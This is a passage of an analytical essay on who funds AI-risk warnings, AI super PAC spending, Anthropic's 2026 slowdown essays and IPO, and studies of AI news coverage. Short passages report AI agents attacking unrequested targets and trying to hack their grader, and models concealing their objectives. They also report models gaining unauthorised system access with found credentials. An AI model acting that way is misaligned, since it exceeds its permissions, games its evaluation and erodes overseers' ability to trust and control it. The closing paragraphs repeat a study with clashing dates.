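Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that the warnings come from an organised industry. In her account, a few billionaires connected with effective altruism fund institutes, campaign groups and training programmes that spread the fear of extinction, and the public mistakes them for independent voices. David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, has made much the same charge. The usual reply is that a company may win customers by frightening people, but philanthropists have no product to sell and only lose money by funding warnings.

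Weiss-Blatt and Sacks are right that the money is concentrated, and this can mislead the public by affecting which opinions people hear, even if nobody changes an opinion to please a donor. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI researchers are worried about extinction, and a donor hires those 20 to study it full-time. A journalist who calls the organisations that study AI risk will find that everyone there is worried, although the other 80 researchers are not. A survey of the whole field, like the one AI Impacts runs, avoids most of this problem, though some of its funding came from the same circle of donors.

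Some of the philanthropists own part of an AI company, which weakens the reply that they have nothing to sell. Zhou points out that Moskovitz and Tallinn both took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, a 0.5% stake (an invented figure) would be worth $5 billion. If the owner of that stake had also paid for all of Coefficient's $157 million of safety grants, the grants would have had to raise Anthropic's share price by more than 3% for the owner to recover the money. Perhaps they could, since safety research helps the labs directly because customers don't want a model that misbehaves. But warnings encourage the backlash and regulation that Anthropic lists among the dangers to its business, so the net effect on the price could easily be negative. Moskovitz has also signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of his fortune, so much of any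 gain would presumably go to more grants.

The order of events also suggests that the two donors did not invent their fears about AI to raise the value of their shares, just as it suggests that Amodei did not invent his to sell Claude. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, four years before Anthropic's funding round, and Tallinn was funding work on AI risk before either company existed.

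The shares could still influence which remedy a donor prefers, because someone who owns part of Anthropic has a reason to favour careful labs over a ban on all labs. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter, which asked every lab, including Anthropic, to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Signing is weak evidence that he acted against his investment, since Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and a pause would have let it catch up. A better test would be whether groups that depend on these donors' money criticise Anthropic less than its rivals for the same conduct.

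The accusers have interests too. Sacks made his career investing in technology companies, and Weiss-Blatt's newsletter attracts readers who already think fears about AI are overblown.

### Leading the Future and Meta

The industry's own campaigns run mostly through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but they can take money from non-profits that don't have to name theirs. Critics call this money "dark money".

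Leading the Future, the largest AI network, launched in August 2025. It favours light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A third, Building the Future, appeared late in the campaign to back supporters of data centres.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from official filings, puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million. That figure seems to count $5 million twice, because NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that the lead committee passed that amount to Think Big in 2025. The total from outside donors is therefore about $76 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. These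 four people supplied about 99% of the money, a much higher concentration than anyone has shown among the funders of AI safety.

In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is over $60 million more than its filings show. The difference may consist of pledges that donors had not yet paid, or of money for Build American AI, the network's non-profit arm, which can keep its donors secret. Announcing a large total may also discourage politicians from opposing the network.

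Meta runs its own committees and focuses on the states. It put $65 million into two super PACs to help state candidates friendly to technology companies, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Meta said it was responding to a flood of burdensome AI bills in state legislatures. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that another Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on primaries in Texas, where the company owns data centre campuses and the legislature is about to debate data centres' water use.

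### Anthropic's money on the other side

Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, lead a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that the group could not spend either gift on influencing elections.

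The condition matters less than it seems to. If Public First Action already planned to spend $40 million on public education, Anthropic's gifts pay for that and free $40 million of other people's donations for campaigns. Public First Action passed at least $23 million to its super PACs. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said in June that it had raised more than $80 million. Only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic, and the public doesn't know who gave most of the rest. This might be awkward for a movement that demands transparency from AI companies. Transformer, a publication that sympathises with the cause, called for more disclosure in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

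Anthropic's staff can give directly to the super PACs, which can spend the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists five colleagues who together gave another $2.2 million, including almost $1 million from Peter Lofgren, a technical employee.

| Network | Raised from outside donors | Spent on candidates | Largest disclosed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $76 million | $37.6 million | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $75 million |
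| Public First | About $30 million | $26.4 million | Public First Action, at least $23 million; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million |
| Meta's committees | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by 22 June | Meta |
| All AI super PACs in federal races | No reliable total | $79 million by 3 November | The donors above, with some others |

The first two rows come from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings that the two trackers compile. For Public First, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* covers the Democratic arm and its *Defending Our Values PAC* covers the Republican arm. Fundraising figures stop at various dates between June and October, and spending runs to 1 December. Meta's row is the least complete because state races have separate filings. The $1.9 million figure comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker. *A crypto and AI money guide to election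 night* (White, 2026) gives the $79 million, which is $15 million more than the first two networks spent together. Other committees presumably account for most of the difference.

The table shows that the president of OpenAI funded one side while Anthropic and its chief executive funded the other, so it is hard to treat the labs as a single interest that uses fear to obtain regulation. Anthropic alone could still be seeking regulatory capture. Its $40 million is about one part in 25,000 of a company worth $1 trillion, so a law that made Anthropic even slightly more valuable would repay the gifts, which makes them weak evidence of sincerity. The same reasoning applies to donations from a venture capital firm with billions of dollars in AI start-ups.

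Self-interest explains the employees' gifts less well. An employee who holds $20 million of shares and gives away $1 million would profit only if that gift alone raised the share price by more than 5%, which is implausible when the gift makes up about 3% of one network's funds. Such donors probably just want the law to pass.

### What the election money bought

More than a third of the two networks' spending went into the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, came second. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining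 an ally. The spending may still have deterred other legislators, who now know that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising, but nobody can measure this effect by counting the bills they decide not to write.

After that the money went mainly to safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated for The Intercept that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. White, who also tracks cryptocurrency money, thinks that spending on candidates who are sure to win buys or rewards loyalty and improves a committee's win record. Leading the Future made one large exception, spending about $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

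The advertisements show what the committees thought would persuade voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan mentions AI. The committees would have had good reason to repeat the industry's promises if voters found them attractive.

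Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate power, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Claypool has an interest in making this claim, but voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, as Stan noted.

### Paying online creators

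Both sides also pay influencers. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, has sponsored videos by YouTube creators, and Leading the Future's network has paid influencers to campaign against strict regulation.

Sponsorship can give video creators a financial reason to cover AI. Suppose a video gets 500,000 views and earns $5,000 from ordinary advertising, or $10 per 1,000 views. If a sponsor pays $20,000 for a segment on AI risk or the benefits of AI, the video earns $25,000, five times what it would have earned from advertising alone. This can affect what audiences see even if the creator says nothing false. Viewers who notice the sponsor's name can discount the message, but some will take it as the opinion of a person they have followed for years.

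Comparing a creator's sponsored videos with their earlier, unpaid ones gives some evidence of whether they are sincere. A creator who talked about extinction for years before ControlAI sponsored them is more likely to be sincere than one who normally reviews phones. The same comparison works for influencers who suddenly start posting about federal pre-emption.

### How donations can reward alarm

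Non-profits have no shareholders, but their staff's salaries and their leaders' influence depend on donors believing that the problem is serious. Suppose a foundation compares causes by multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability. If a group that studies AI concludes that the chance of catastrophe is 1% instead of 10%, its cause becomes a tenth as important in the foundation's calculation. An honest finding could therefore lose the group its grant, and its researchers know this before they start. Vinsel made a similar complaint about academics.

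Having an opponent also helps a group raise money. Public First began as a response to Leading the Future, and its organisers attributed their surge in donations to anger at the pro-AI committees' spending. Groups that oppose all such spending have the same incentive. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leading figures, and argues that money on this scale drowns out ordinary voters. The Center is a non-profit that works on campaign finance, and it raises money more easily when people find such totals shocking, though its total may still be right.

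Donors find exaggeration hard to detect because they don't use what they pay for. Someone who buys a bad phone notices, but a donor who pays to lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% can't tell from the outcome whether the money worked, failed or went towards a danger that never existed.

A donor who sincerely wants to reduce the risk has a strong reason to resist exaggeration, because money spent on an imaginary danger can't go towards a real one. Such a donor could pay sceptics to challenge the grantees' arguments and promise not to cut a group's funding if it finds that the risk is lower than it thought. Donors could also ask for dated forecasts and review them when the dates pass. After Buterin's gift, the Future of Life Institute had much less need to frighten people into donating, but a group with a large endowment can also ignore donors who tell it that it is wrong.

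Public disclosure is a weaker restraint. American charities have to publish tax returns that show their income and their leaders' pay, but most can keep donors' names private. Super PACs name their donors and list their payments, yet in May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center alleged in an FEC complaint that Think Big and American Mission had used shell companies to hide who they were really paying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*).

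## Anthropic's 2026 slowdown call and share sale

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation and an essay by the company's chief executive brought fears about AI to an enormous audience. Ten weeks later, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history. If claims of doom help AI companies raise money, this sale is a good place to look for evidence, because shareholders can check the share price every day, while donors who pay to reduce extinction risk can't see what their money bought.

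### Coxon's post and Amodei's essay

On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had sent regulators a confidential draft prospectus for a share sale. Three days later it published a blog post arguing that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 2 September Fortune (2026) quoted another post, in which the company promised to say more about pacing "in the coming weeks".

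On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger supported him, estimating a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

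Coxon's post had 24.1 million views at an early count and passed 110 million within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's argument was not new, so it can't explain why his post drew 18 times as many views as Leike's. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had turned against data centres since February and was readier to believe bad news about AI. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

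Hubinger's reply came weeks before a share sale that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people treated it as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. It would have been odd marketing, because companies hinting at their product's power don't usually have a senior scientist announce that nobody there knows how to control the next version. But a blunder can bring in customers too, and the episode must have introduced Anthropic to many people who had never heard of it.

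In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, but he now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

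His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

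By that night Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei, and Satya Nadella did too, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Neither the Trump administration nor China took up the call, Parekh wrote. The White House later moved partway. It agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators, as Amodei noted in November.

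Anthropic's promise of 2 September shows that it was planning a statement before Coxon resigned, so the essay was not just damage control. That doesn't address the complaint from critics such as Karpf that Amodei called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares. The June post came three days after the confidential filing, which fits their suspicion. But Anthropic had also raised $65 billion from private investors in late May, and when a company raises money this often, almost any warning will come close to a deal.

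### How share prices moved on 14 September

Investors had their first chance to react on Monday 14 September. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet, so the reaction could only appear in other companies' share prices. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell by more than 3% that morning and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell by almost 6%. Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, while Amazon fell by about 1.6%.

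Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, attributed the split to who pays for data centres. If progress slows, Microsoft and Google can stop building and keep earning from the data centres they already have, but Nvidia loses the orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and others time to catch up.

*Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, said before the markets opened that chipmakers might fall the most in any sell-off. Because the prediction came true, it is better evidence that the warning affected chip shares than an explanation made up afterwards would be. But investors also had other bad news that morning. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and markets increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise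 interest rates that week.

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of a company's own news on its share price from the effect of the wider market. They use past prices to estimate how far the share normally moves when the market moves by 1%, predict the day's move from that, and subtract the prediction from the actual move. Suppose oil and interest rates pushed the whole market down by 1% that morning. This figure and the shares' normal sensitivities below are invented, but the share price moves are roughly the real ones.

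- Nvidia normally moves 1.8% for every 1% move in the market, so it should have fallen by 1.8%. It fell by 3%, which leaves a fall of 1.2 points to explain.
- Microsoft normally moves by 1%, so it should have fallen by 1%. It rose by 1.6%, which leaves a rise of 2.6 points to explain.

The remainder then has to be compared with the share's usual unexplained moves. If Nvidia often moves 2% for no obvious reason, a remainder of 1.2 points means very little. If Microsoft's unexplained moves are usually smaller than 1%, 2.6 points is a lot. The rises in Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are therefore the better sign that investors were reacting to the call for a slowdown, because expensive oil and higher interest rates should have pushed those shares down too.

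None of this supports the theory that doom sells. If investors had taken the warnings as proof of AI's power, shares in the company that sells the chips should have risen. Investors seem to have read the essay as news about spending instead. Shares in Alphabet and Amazon, the two largest Anthropic shareholders in this group, moved in opposite directions, so the prices also don't clearly show what investors thought the essay did for Anthropic.

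But Amodei's essay combined a warning with a proposal, and only the proposal threatened chip sales. A study of 9 to 11 September, after Coxon's post and before the essay, would come closer to testing the effect of a warning alone.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. Its risk factors run to 69,800 of about 240,000 words and would take nearly five hours to read, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Meta's risk factors had 15,600 words. But those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400, so length alone doesn't show that a company thinks its product might kill everyone.

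In its short passage on existential risk, Anthropic links the danger particularly to misused, weaponized or highly autonomous AI, and adds that people at the company share the concern.

Other parts are more specific and probably more useful to a reader who wants to know how dangerous the models are:

- Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.
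- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Nolan quotes the company's admission that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".
- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.
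- The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

The prospectus also describes who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, and the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. New shareholders who think the warnings are bad for business therefore can't vote to stop them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

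Mowshowitz wrote that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using Claude to build better versions of Claude. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". A lab can consistently race while asking for a law that would slow everyone down, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't intend to do most of the pacing alone. But someone who read only Amodei's essay would not guess that Anthropic plans to beat its rivals through the process he fears.

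Mills called these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down. They were making different comparisons. The prospectus is extreme compared with those of other companies but mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say. Hubinger gives a probability of over 10% and Amodei one of 10% to 25%, while the prospectus states that AI "could" pose such a risk. Mowshowitz also objects that the company mentions the danger only briefly, in the passive voice, and treats alignment failures mostly as ordinary engineering problems. He has long argued that the danger is grave and wants companies to say so more loudly, but readers can check his comparison against the text.

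### What disclosure law rewards

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important falsehood or left out something important that belonged in it. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can recover up to the amount the shares have fallen below the offer price.

Suppose a Claude model causes a disaster and Anthropic's shares fall from their offer price of $83 to $50. If the company knew about the danger and left it off its list of risks, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion for the 1,127 million shares it eventually sold in the offering. If the danger was listed, that claim would be very hard to win. Lawyers can add the warning in a few hours, and an investor put off by an exaggerated warning owns no shares and so has no loss to sue over.

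A sensible lawyer would therefore list extinction as a risk even for a client who thought the chance was one in a million. The State of AI argues that a warning in a prospectus carries more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings, because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors. That is right about statements of fact, such as the four break-ins, which Anthropic could not safely invent or hide, but much less persuasive about predictions. The prospectus is the one document in which predicting catastrophe protects the company, so the prediction's presence there does not show that Anthropic is promoting its technology or that it believes catastrophe is likely.

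The law also discourages companies from describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023 a US appeals court let Facebook's shareholders pursue a claim that the company had described misuse of user data by outsiders as a risk when it knew such misuse had already occurred. This legal risk is probably why Anthropic reported its models' break-ins as things that had happened.

Warnings made outside the prospectus create a legal risk for Anthropic that critics of fear marketing rarely mention. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic lists its public statements about AI risk as a danger because they "may be used against us in litigation". If a Claude model ever does serious harm, the victims' lawyers could quote Hubinger's 10% figure as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

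Before a share sale, the law restricts optimistic statements more than pessimistic ones. Anthropic's June announcement cited the rule that lets a company describe a planned sale only in outline, and regulators can treat promotional statements in that period as an illegal attempt to sell shares early. A prediction of vast profits would have worried Anthropic's lawyers more than a warning of catastrophe. This may have slightly tilted what the public heard that summer toward warnings, although Amodei's essay began with cures for most major diseases.

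Chakravorti himself complains that the prospectus covers harms only when they might cost Anthropic money. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and nothing on workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. He recommends starting from a register of AI harms that he runs, so he has a small interest in the idea. But he is right that the prospectus's 69,800 words about risks to shareholders are a poor guide to risks to the public.

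### The sale and its two valuations

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78. It sold 956 million shares, and existing shareholders sold nearly 24 million for about $2 billion. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million from the company. In total, Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion before fees.

The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the $83 IPO price, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). If the shares would otherwise have moved one for one with the index, the gain beyond the market's move was about 19 percentage points. But this is not a proper event study, because Anthropic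 and its banks chose the IPO price, and companies and their banks usually set it a little low to make sure everything sells. The first-day gain also went to the buyers, not to Anthropic.

Press reports valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it set the price and at $1.3 trillion at the close, after its shares had risen 17% that day. The second valuation is lower because it is based on fewer shares. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 18.1 billion shares for the first and 13.4 billion for the second. The larger number, the fully diluted count, includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those for employees with options.

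| Moment | Price | Value on 13.4 billion shares | Value on 18.1 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| High, 19 November | $114.99 | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Close, 20 November | About $88.90 | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

When Anthropic published its price range before the sale, headlines gave values from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced the gap to the same difference in share counts. That difference also affects how disappointing the sale looks. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) compared the $1.3 trillion with an earlier hope of $2 trillion, a shortfall of 35%. If the $2 trillion included promised shares, it should be compared with $1.8 trillion, and the shortfall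 is about 12%.

Anthropic's share price fell 8.5% on the second day as investors sold AI shares generally, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026). It dipped below $83 during the following week.

### What the slowdown cost Anthropic

On 30 November, ten days after the sale closed, Amodei published a second essay, which announced the company's 14-day wait and contained his proposals for a federal law. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The company moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned.

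*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues while the training run waits, which makes up for most of the delay. The paper also estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

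Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had said that a slowdown should buy an extra year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate us from the dangerous stage, the waits would total only 84 days.

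Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates are not independent. Lifland's group also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and low estimates support its argument that partial measures are not enough. But its estimate for the 14-day wait was more favorable to Anthropic than its headline figure for the training delay, which suggests it wasn't simply trying to make the company look bad.

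These estimates measure how much the delay helps the public. Whether it is a costly signal depends on how much it hurts Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 10% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost the company about $0.8 billion, or around 0.05% of its value at the offer price. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic used the idle chips to serve customers, and much larger if customers permanently left for a rival during the delay. On these numbers the delay is a real expense, but a company could easily accept it for the sake of its reputation.

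Amodei could have made the signal stronger by announcing the delay before the sale, when a fall in the price would have reduced what Anthropic raised. The shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh. On 13.4 billion shares, that is a gain of almost $100 billion, over 100 times the loss in the example. It is unclear whether the essay caused the rise. The shares were on only their seventh day of trading, which is far too short a history for an event study, and an 8% move was not unusual for them, since they had gained 17% on one day and lost 8.5% on the next. If the essay did cause the rise, slowing down benefited Anthropic financially, and this would be the best evidence yet that caution is good for business.

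In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic seems to stress its sacrifices to the public and play them down to shareholders. That would make sense if sacrifices impress customers and recruits but worry investors.

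### Whether the warnings helped the sale

Anthropic issued alarming warnings and then sold a record dollar value of shares, as people who think such warnings attract investors would have predicted. People who think the warnings repel investors can argue that the shares would have sold for $95 without them. One sale can't decide between these views, because nobody can observe how the same offering would have gone that week without Coxon's post, Amodei's essay and the passage on extinction.

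Revenue alone explains much of the offer price. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, when its annualized revenue was $47 billion. By the third quarter, annualized revenue had risen 43%, to about $67 billion. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which is about 47% above the May valuation after subtracting the roughly $80 billion of new money. The comparison is crude, since the two valuations may not count shares in quite the same way, but it leaves little of the increase for the warnings to explain. The warnings could still have helped indirectly by attracting customers, but a share price can't show why customers signed up.

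On 6 September, just before Coxon resigned, traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, put the chance that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion or more on its first day at about 60%, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic closed below $2 trillion on either share count. This is only weak evidence that the warnings hurt, because a 60% forecast is wrong four times in ten. Other events between the forecast and the sale could also have lowered the valuation. Anthropic's growth slowed, voters elected opponents of data centres to Congress, and Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over a scandal.

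A better test would use the betting prices. People could trade on Anthropic's future value throughout September, including the weekend of Amodei's essay, so a researcher could compare the odds an hour before Coxon's post with the odds a day later, and do the same for the essay. The result would still cover only one company. OpenAI's planned share sale will provide a second case, though the two companies differ in many ways besides how often they talk about extinction.

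Amodei describes a recruiting benefit that would hardly show up in a share sale. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. Few researchers can build frontier models, so a lab that attracts more of them by taking danger seriously benefits even if its customers and shareholders never read its warnings. Coxon joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 for its reputation for safety, but had left by September.

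## What content analyses of AI news coverage show

Most people learn what AI companies claim from the news. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes two opposite complaints about that news. One is that journalists repeat the industry's promises without questioning them. The other, which many computer scientists make in private, is that journalists are obsessed with "killer robots". Anyone can find articles to support either complaint, so examples don't settle much. In a content analysis, researchers instead sort a sample of articles into defined categories by a fixed rule and count the results.

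### How researchers count stories

A representative sample of AI news is hard to collect. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched twelve English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. Only 8,924 were mainly about AI. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) began with 921,057 web addresses, kept the 178,172 that belonged to recognised news outlets, and could download only 31,252. The rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages, so the sample leans towards news that people can read for free.

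The researchers then write a codebook that defines each category and settles doubtful cases, such as whether an article that quotes somebody scoffing at extinction counts as an article about extinction. To check that the definitions are clear, two people separately code the same articles, for example by marking whether each one presents AI as dangerous, and then compare their answers.

| | Coder B: dangerous | Coder B: not dangerous | Total |
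|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: dangerous | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Coder A: not dangerous | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 articles, but they would often agree even if they were guessing. If A marks 25% of articles at random and B marks 30%, both will say "dangerous" 7.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.30) and both will say "not dangerous" 52.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.70), which makes 60% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 40% that the coders actually achieved:

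κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories such as extinction. If two coders each mark five out of 100 articles as being about extinction, and only two of these are the same, they still agree on 94 articles. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37.

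Most recent studies use a language model to read the articles, which lets a small team cover thousands of them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this method leads to wrong conclusions. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The error rate was about 5% for detecting humour but over 65% for classifying frames with some models and prompts. Missed differences were more common than false ones. Using 100 human labels protected better against false findings than using 100,000 labels from a model.

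Current models probably make fewer mistakes, since Baumann and colleagues found that errors fell as models improved. But the main studies of AI news used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its maker, OpenAI, is also one of the companies in the news. Nobody has shown that this biased the labels, and a comparison with human coders would reveal any serious slant.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and had three online workers label each one. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was about AI and marked any hopes or fears it contained, such as "AI will improve healthcare" or "losing control of AI".

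"Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found that optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. AI coverage fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that raised concerns about losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Horvitz worked at Microsoft, which stood to benefit from optimism about AI, but online workers labelled the articles.

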